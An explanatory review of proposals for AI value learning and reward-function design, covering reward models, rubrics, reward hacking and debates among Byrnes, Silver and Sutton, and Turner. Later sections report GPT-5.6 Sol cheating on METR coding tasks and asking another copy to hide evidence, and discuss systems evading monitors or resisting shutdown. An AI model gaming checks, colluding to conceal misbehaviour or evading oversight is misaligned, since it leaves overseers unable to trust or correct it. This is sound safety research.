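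Finally, people may not have a single reward function. Suppose one learning system in a person assigns a reward of 5 to company and 2 to sweets, while another assigns 1 to company and 4 to sweets. An AI choosing between an evening with friends and a box of chocolates for that person would make opposite choices depending on which system it used. It could average the two, but its designers would have to choose the weights unless the brain combines the systems by a fixed rule. Butlin also allows that reinforcement learning may be a poor model of how people value things, in which case there would be no reward function to learn.

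An AI with this target needs the complete list of basic rewards, which no one has agreed on, including the magnitude of each. If its list left out the company of other people, the AI would rate a solitary, well-fed life as excellent and would not treat the person's complaints as evidence against that rating.

Whether the AI should let the smoker smoke depends on the sizes of the rewards and how much delay reduces their weight. Suppose nicotine is innately rewarding and each year of smoking brings a reward of 10, but after 30 years she gets an illness with a reward of −500. If each year's delay reduces a reward's weight by 5%, the smoking is worth 157 and the illness −107, so the AI should let her smoke. If each year's delay reduces it by only 1%, the smoking is worth 260 and the illness −370, so the AI should stop her. The reward function doesn't contain the discount rate, so the AI would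 have to get it from somewhere else. Her false belief doesn't affect the result, because the illness would be just as bad whatever she believed. But her wish to be independent counts only if it is innate.

### Values as concepts with feelings attached

An AI could instead learn the values that people have acquired. Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that it can't learn them from a record of preferences alone, because the record leaves out what goes on inside the person. In one experiment, children could point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they would get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five and so got two. Taken literally, a record of their choices would show that they preferred fewer treats.

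An AI also can't tell from a bare preference what to do when the world changes. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the space above their land, with no upper limit. Once there were aeroplanes, that would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Sotala suggests that people could accept this because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. An AI that knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership could not have predicted that they would accept the change.

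Sotala defines human values as concepts that group together situations in which a person has received reward. These concepts become pleasant or unpleasant to think about, and the person comes to value them for their own sake. The feelings can spread, much as value spread from the mouse's cheese to the sound before it. For example, someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later feel anxious whenever anyone might suggest one.

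Part of Sotala's evidence that concepts form in this way comes from a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program formed similar representations of screens that looked different but had similar values. So learning from reward can organize a machine's concepts by value, though this is only indirect evidence about people.

An AI built on this idea would first map what a particular person finds rewarding, then the person's concepts and the feelings attached to those concepts. It would use this map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it could estimate how much reward the person would get from living that way, and so how they would come to feel about it. It would judge its own actions by the same map, so it would not rewrite the person's brain to make them easier to please unless their present values supported it.

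Sotala lists food, pain, emotional reactions and moral intuitions as sources of reward, and suggests that Deci and Ryan's three needs might be others. He offers the list only as an illustration, because he thinks an AI could find the rest itself if given a suitable definition of a source of reward. That is optimistic, since psychologists have had a workable definition of a primary reinforcer for decades without completing the list.

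Still, a mistake in the list would do less damage here than under Butlin's target. An AI that directly measured a man's feelings about his friends would learn that he valued them, even if its list left out company. But it would make mistakes about things he had never experienced. For example, it might predict that he would soon be happy living alone on a comfortable island.

Suppose that, for the smoker, the thought of a cigarette has a pleasantness of 6 and the thought of being a smoker has a pleasantness of −8. Sotala can count both as values, and he suggests representing an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user. He had hoped to exclude compulsions by counting what people like rather than what they merely want, but this doesn't exclude the woman's smoking, because she likes it. He also admits that his account doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes,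 and thinks it may need separate parts of the mind that pursue short-term and long-term reward.

To resolve such conflicts, the AI would predict what the person would conclude after thinking about both sides. Sotala notes that the conclusion might depend on the order in which the person considered things. He sees this as an opportunity for the AI to steer people towards the conclusion that is easiest to satisfy, provided that their present values allowed it. The smoker, for example, might learn to be content with smoking. Her wish to quit would presumably rule this out, but that wish is one side of the conflict the AI is supposed to resolve.

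### Inferring values from other values

People have opinions about far more things than they ever get to act on. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so no record of his behaviour would reveal this. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way, because a scorpion would threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health. He proposes that an AI should reason the same way, inferring some values from others.

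His formula for the value of an outcome o is:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over all the other outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is the value that o has in itself. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with respect to x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o doesn't occur. In his example of Miriam's flu vaccination, suppose she values flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact of vaccination is then −100 × 0.05 − (−100 × 0.20) = −5 + 20 = 15. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, its total value is 15. If Miriam knew she was already immune, the vaccine would make no difference and its value would be 0.

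An AI can also reason backward from actions to desires. If it sees Miriam get the vaccine and knows what she believes about it, it can infer that she doesn't want flu. A record of only the total value of each outcome would not show that one value depended on the other.

The explanations have to end somewhere. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume, who imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. In the formula, the explanations end at r, so r includes the missing list of basic rewards. For an adult, r must also include whatever that person has learned to want for its own sake, as Parkinson's rats learned to want a cue.

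If r is wrong, the AI will find the wrong reasons for what people do. Suppose a man has dinner with his brother every Sunday, and the AI has left company out of r. It may conclude that he goes for the free meal and would be just as happy to have it delivered to his flat.

The method is more reliable for catastrophes. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI could infer that people don't want an unprecedented disaster, because it would damage so many things they care about. The AI could probably infer this even from a poor list of basic rewards, since any plausible list includes hunger and injury, and a disaster would bring both. The details of the list matter more when an outcome is good in some ways and bad in others.

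The smoker's case is one of these. Suppose another year of smoking has a value of 10 in itself and being dependent has a value of −12. She gives getting a particular illness a value of −100 and thinks her risk is 5% whether or not she smokes, so by her beliefs smoking has no impact through illness. The total is 10 − 12 = −2, and she wants to quit. If smoking actually raises her risk to 25%, that impact is −25 + 5 = −20, and her total with accurate beliefs would be −22. Both totals favour quitting, so the AI can help her quit without deciding whether her present beliefs or accurate ones should count.

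De Font-Reaulx raises a harder case, in which a person values smoking only because she falsely believes it hardly affects her health. If she didn't mind being dependent, her total would be 10 on her present beliefs and −10 on accurate ones. He leaves open which of these an AI should follow.

The formula doesn't explain why the woman keeps buying cigarettes when smoking has a value of −2. An AI that trusted her behaviour would conclude that being dependent bothers her less than she says. It could also be wrong about what she gets from smoking. Perhaps most of the 10 comes from talking to colleagues on cigarette breaks. An AI whose list of rewards left out other people's company would attribute the 10 to nicotine and recommend patches, when a regular coffee with the same colleagues might help her more.

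### Norms for an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an AI should target some quantity inside a person. They doubt that the concept of a human reward function is coherent, and cite Butlin's discussion of it. They don't think preferences are a good target either, because people construct them from more basic values and reasons. In their model, a person judges the options by separate standards, such as safety or beauty, then weighs these judgements against each other where possible, and decides.

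People sometimes can't weigh the things they value against each other. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country with no political freedom might find neither option better. An AI that assumed that people can rank all their options might push this person towards one country before they had formed a preference.

Preferences also change. An AI could allow for false beliefs by working out what a person would want if they were better informed. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences can also adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment without the person becoming better informed. An AI that tried to satisfy current preferences might also change them for the worse.

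Some human preferences are bad. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention sociopaths and sadists as a reason to doubt that AI systems should follow human preferences at all. DeepMind (2020), summarizing a paper on AI and human values, says that technical work alone can't settle which values to choose.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant would meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants, and it leaves hard choices to the user. It puts the user's values ahead of a passing request that conflicts with them, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. The people affected by a system would negotiate its norms. They might let copyright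 holders veto the copying of their work even if most users would enjoy the results.

This proposal depends less on the missing list than the others do. A rule against giving a user's secrets to strangers works whether or not privacy is innately rewarding. But a rule against manipulation requires some idea of how an assistant could change what people value. Suppose approval is innately rewarding, as Byrnes thinks, and the negotiators don't realize this. They might allow an assistant to praise its users constantly, and some users might come to depend on it for company. The negotiators could notice the harm and change the rule without knowing which innate reward had caused it, though perhaps only after many people had been affected.

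Norms also have problems that a perfect list wouldn't solve. People may not agree on them, and those with more power may get better terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could sometimes follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. But to predict such an agreement, an AI would still need to know a good deal about each side's preferences.

A good assistant would tell the smoker that smoking is dangerous and help her plan how to quit. If she asks a week later where she can buy cigarettes, the assistant could tell her, out of respect for her right to decide, or it could first remind her of the plan and ask whether she still wants to quit. The norm that her values can take priority over a passing request favours the reminder, but it doesn't determine how many times the assistant should ask before answering. If she still wants to quit, knowing whether she misses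 the nicotine or the company will help the assistant give better advice.

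## Writing reward functions for AI systems

Training a good assistant for the smoker by reinforcement learning requires a number for every reply the assistant gives. Developers of language models get this number from a model of people's choices between replies, from a program that checks answers, or from another language model that grades replies against written criteria. None of these methods uses a list of basic human rewards, so training can begin without one, but each method leaves out part of what people want.

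### Scores learned from comparisons

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a system first learn a reward function from the user's feedback, then learn to act in ways that maximize it. This suits tasks that have no correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers could say which poem they prefer, even though few could write a formula for a good one.

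The learned function, called a reward model, gives each reply a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. In training, each human choice produces a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If they pick B, the penalty is 1.31, and training changes the scores more.

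Lambert reports that most preference training of language models uses reward models of this kind. But the score doesn't record why people preferred a reply, or which people did. Suppose 60 out of 100 people choose a brief reply over a thorough one. The best-fitting scores for the two replies would differ by about 0.4 whether everyone was nearly indifferent and chose the brief reply 60% of the time, or 60 people always wanted brevity and 40 always wanted detail. A system that only maximized this reward would give brief replies to all 100 people.

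Lambert points out that the preferences of people comparing options can shift as they judge one example after another, although the method treats each judgement as independent. The way a screen displays the options can also affect their choice.

### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, software can often assign rewards without human judges. It compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against a set of tests, and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits such verifiable rewards with strong gains in both fields. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using software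 that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Checking only the final answer doesn't test the reasoning behind it. If a model makes two arithmetic errors that cancel out, it gets the full reward of 1, and training makes both errors more likely. Lambert describes process reward models, which instead score each step of the reasoning as correct (1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1). These would catch both errors, but someone has to label the steps, and a series of correct steps can still fail to reach an answer. For code, the reward covers only what the programmers thought to test, so a program can pass every test even if nobody else could maintain it.

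### Rubrics and constitutions

Medical advice and essays have no answer key, so developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model decide which criteria each reply meets. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers now use this method widely, even for high-stakes tasks, and attempts to improve it still rely on the model's judgments.

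A constitution is a longer document that sets out how a model should behave in general. A reader's comment on Byrnes's essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describes how Anthropic's constitution can serve as a source of reward, with another language model acting as judge and interpreting it to produce the number. A constitution can cover far more situations than a rubric for one question, but the judge still has to weigh its principles against each other. If they include both honesty and kindness, the judge has to decide how bluntly an answer should tell the smoker what she is doing to her lungs.

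Rubrics leave out whatever their writers forget. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a case that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, in which about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that a reply could meet by including something, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy. After training, the model met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%. Its replies became more complete, but also much less concise and somewhat less accurate. The judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. Some criteria rewarded advice to see a doctor, which a model can give by adding the same sentence to every reply.

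A better judge helps with only part of this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes cases where the judge credits a reply with meeting a criterion it doesn't meet from cases where the criteria omit something important. Stronger judges made the first kind of failure much less common but didn't eliminate it. They could do little about the second, because a judge that applies an incomplete rubric perfectly still rewards the wrong replies. One remedy is to drop a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model isn't always trained on the same criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training starts.

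### Reward hacking and the GPT-5.6 Sol test

These failures are cases of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward in a way that makes it worse at what the designers wanted. Learned reward models are vulnerable too. *RubricArmor* cites work by Gao and colleagues in which training against a reward model at first raised the score from a second model, which stood in for people's true preferences, but further training lowered it.

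A June 2026 test shows how much can depend on the way a developer scores such behaviour. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model OpenAI had just introduced in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The test contained over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

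Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate therefore depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
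|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, and METR considers estimates as high as 270 hours well beyond what its tasks can measure. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

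METR was testing Sol rather than training it, so Sol received no reward for these scores. But a developer could use the same tasks and automatic checks to assign rewards in training. Every undetected cheat would then earn a reward of 1, and the model would learn to do more of whatever had worked. METR could reconsider its scoring after seeing the results, but in training the reward would already have changed the model by the time anyone looked.

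### Rewards from measurements

Silver and Sutton think the next generation of AI systems will learn mostly from their own experience, over months or years, and will need rewards suited to that. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a system's proposal without waiting to see how it turns out. An expert who rates a cake recipe without tasting the cake can only reward recipes that look good on paper. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, the system can discover a good recipe that no expert would have approved.

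They therefore propose grounded rewards, which come from measurable effects in the world, such as exam results, profits, carbon dioxide levels, heart rate, hunger, pleasure and pain. They don't try to say which of these matter most to people. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements to suit each user's goal. The system would maximize these measurements from moment to moment, while feedback on the user's satisfaction would train the network to choose better ones over a longer period.

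Suppose a user asks for help with getting fit, and the network starts with this reward:

reward = 0.7 × thousands of steps + 0.3 × hours of sleep

With weights of 0.7 per thousand steps and 0.3 per hour of sleep, a day with 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep scores 5.6 + 2.1 = 7.7. A day with 12,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep scores 8.4 + 1.5 = 9.9, so the system recommends long walks late at night. When the user complains of being tired, the network swaps the two weights. The first day now scores 7.3 and the second 7.1, so the system stops recommending the late walks.

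Silver and Sutton expect such corrections to work for more serious mistakes. If a system began turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the planet's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another, and acknowledge that this approach gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way, but argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal would produce a system indifferent to whether people live or die. He first objects to the measurements. If steps are whatever a wearable tracker counts, the system can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker registers 100,000 steps and the user sleeps 7 hours, the score is 72.1 with the first pair of weights and 34.9 with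 the second. Both are far higher than real walking and sleep could produce in a day. Moving all the weight to sleep wouldn't help, because the system could drug the user.

Silver and Sutton's network can search through many combinations of measurements, but Byrnes thinks a sufficiently capable system could exploit every one of them, so he considers all of the options dangerous. A goal that sounds harmless can also give a system reasons to do unwanted things if it has enough time. To help someone learn Spanish over five years, it might accumulate money in case that proves useful, or bribe the examiner.

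A defender can reply that the user would complain as soon as the tracker went on the paint shaker. Byrnes accepts that this kind of correction works today. Developers train a system, see what it does, and if they dislike the result, switch it off and change the reward. But he expects the method to fail once a system can plan well enough to anticipate being switched off, because it can then hide what it is doing or force the user to give good feedback. The dispute is about what a system learns while people can still correct it. It will look for ways around later corrections if the early ones only teach it which actions bring complaints, but not if they give it a lasting concern for the user.

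Events since then have not quite matched either side's expectations. When discussing his essay, Byrnes guessed that the dishonesty of OpenAI's model o3 came from a minor training fault that companies would fix very soon without any new ideas. By June 2026, Sol was cheating more than any public model METR had tested on the same software. Correction was therefore already harder than Byrnes had supposed, in systems much weaker than the ones he worries about. But Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see, which METR found reassuring because worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

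Limiting the reward to the next hour would remove the motive for five-year schemes. Byrnes thinks this could make a system safer, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Another answer is to reward what people care about instead of measurements that accompany it. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes explains why this is often impossible, using the example of a bird that has to learn to sing. Ideally, the bird would be rewarded for singing well, but genes can't access that idea, or the idea of "don't die", any more than they can access the learned concepts in Turner's argument. Programmers who want a system to support human well-being face a similar difficulty, because they have to write the reward function in code.

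People who write reward functions for AI systems have an advantage over genes because their code can call a language model that can interpret the words "human well-being". The rubric experiments show that a model can apply criteria in plain English to replies no one has seen before, but that the system being trained can still learn to score well with worse replies.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

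Byrnes traces much of the problem to the fact that nearly all artificial reward functions are "behaviorist", meaning they depend only on the system's outward behaviour and the state of the world. For example, a developer who wants to punish lying can do so only when somebody notices the lie, so in practice the system is punished for getting caught.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing a set of tests, 0 for failing and −2 if a monitor catches it cheating. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, so their average reward is 0.3. Cheating always works unless the monitor catches it, which happens 30% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, less than for honest attempts. But if the model finds a way of cheating that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, the average reward for cheating rises to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and training will strengthen that method.

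A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what is happening inside the system. Existing AI research includes one example, curiosity, because a reward for surprise depends on what the learner predicted. Byrnes thinks human social drives work this way. In *Reward Function Design* he imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that vaporizes a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, whereas a system that had learned only to avoid getting caught would have no reason to refuse. His account of sympathy and pride implies that people get rewards and punishments from their own thoughts. If so, he would be punished even for pressing the button in secret, because he would know what he had done.

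It isn't clear that an engineer could copy this safely. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models against their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because doing so might teach the models to conceal their intentions. A reward that read a system's internal activity could create the same pressure, and the system might learn to think about cheating in a form the reward didn't detect. If Byrnes is right about human brains, they must limit this problem somehow, though people are also quite good at avoiding thoughts that would make them feel guilty.

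In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximize it. He finds the same imbalance in the neuroscience that AI researchers draw on, which concentrates on how brains learn from reward and neglects where the reward comes from. He doesn't claim to have a solution, but he wants researchers to find out how the human reward function produces compassion and respect for norms, and then whether a version of it would work in a machine.

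### Whether an AI needs human rewards

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposes giving machines something like an innate list of basic rewards. The system would have a built-in "intrinsic cost", a number that measures its discomfort at each moment, much as pain or hunger might. Engineers would fix this part in advance, and learning could not alter it. A second part, the critic, would learn to predict future intrinsic cost, and the system would choose actions that kept the total cost low. The intrinsic cost corresponds to a reward function and the critic to a value function, with the signs reversed. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could include drives that make the system curious or make it enjoy dealing with people.

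To build a drive to interact with people into an AI system, engineers would need to know what triggers the reward and how large it should be, which psychologists' lists leave out. Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis cursory and flawed, but gives him credit for having a proposal at all.

The results suggest that an AI doesn't need human rewards to be capable, just as an aeroplane doesn't need to flap its wings to fly. AlphaProof learned to prove theorems from a proof checker, without hunger. Sol performs long programming tasks although, as far as anyone knows, it doesn't enjoy company. Byrnes himself expects developers to build powerful and profitable systems without solving the problem of what those systems should care about.

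No one would want to copy the whole human list, either. Hunger would be a nuisance in a household robot, and enjoyment of provoking enemies would be worse. Byrnes is interested only in the part that makes people care about one another, and he says that even this part works only some of the time. Human social drives are a reasonable place to look because they are the best-studied example of a reward function that sometimes produces this concern, but engineers may find another way to produce it.

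### Whether reward becomes the goal

A different objection is that both sides misunderstand what reward does. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, without necessarily making the system want reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to the rubbish, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns that the button causes the reinforcement, Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, since training has never strengthened thoughts about the button. It might even avoid doing so, because pressing the button all day would train it to stop clearing up rubbish.

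Turner argues that training need not eventually produce systems that aim at reward, even though it selects systems that get a lot of it. Evolution selected animals that left many descendants, yet animals don't aim at leaving descendants. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot is rewarded for reaching the only red object in the room, a robot that seeks red things will do as well as one that seeks reward.

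Turner's essay is about methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan ahead, and Turner is less sure about other methods. Turner concedes that some machines might care about reward for its own sake, since some people do. Turner also allows that reward could become a goal if a system practises many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, because reward may be one of the few things the tasks have in common.

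This concession is important because language models train on many tasks. Sol looked for the hidden tests although METR wasn't rewarding it for doing so. That fits Turner's main argument, since a habit that was rewarded in training could persist when there was nothing to gain. It also fits a system that has learned to pursue high scores wherever it finds them, and METR did observe Sol reasoning about how the evaluation worked. The result doesn't show which explanation is correct, but it shows that reward hacking can be a problem even when a system isn't pursuing reward at the time.

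Turner and Byrnes agree on more than the title of Turner's essay suggests. Byrnes points out that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their reward function would favour taking it. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change what they will find rewarding. Turner sees such cases as a reason to worry less about machines that seize their own reward. Byrnes considers them from the designer's point of view. If the brain's designer had wanted people to take the drug, the design would have failed. A developer therefore can't infer a system's goals from its reward function, even if the function is exactly right.

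### What language models learn from text

Byrnes's warnings are mainly about systems that learn nearly everything from reward. Language models, by contrast, learn to continue an enormous amount of human writing before any reinforcement learning. Byrnes illustrates the difference with the example of Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. Someone with no social drives who sees Ahmed learns that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if they already want some, but they feel no pull to join in. A language model that learns from a human sentence becomes more likely to write it, so it comes to do what it observes people doing. Byrnes therefore accepts that kind behavior from such a model is some evidence that it isn't secretly indifferent.

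If so, developers may not need to know how the human reward function produces kindness, because the text already contains the results. It is unclear how much of this remains after further training with rewards. A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* suggests that pretraining on text supplies a range of possible behaviour and that reinforcement learning selects from it. On this view, a model that has read about both honest and dishonest programmers could become honest or dishonest, depending on which behaviour is rewarded.

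Byrnes reported in April 2025 that models with more of this training were showing small but increasing amounts of callous behaviour. METR's results are consistent with that. Sol cheated, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol also tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Sol had surely read many times that cheating and covering it up are wrong, so understanding the norm was not enough to make it comply. However, METR didn't vary the amount of reward training, so its results don't show that it caused the behaviour.

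The rubric case is more direct evidence, because it compares a model before and after training. Judges without a rubric usually preferred the model as it was before training with the rubric. But the judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* are advanced language models, and they could recognize that the replies had become worse without a list of faults. Some of what the rubric left out could therefore be learned from text. A developer could try using the judges' overall verdict as the reward, but the model would then have an incentive to learn their biases. *RubricArmor* reports that models have already done this with other judges.
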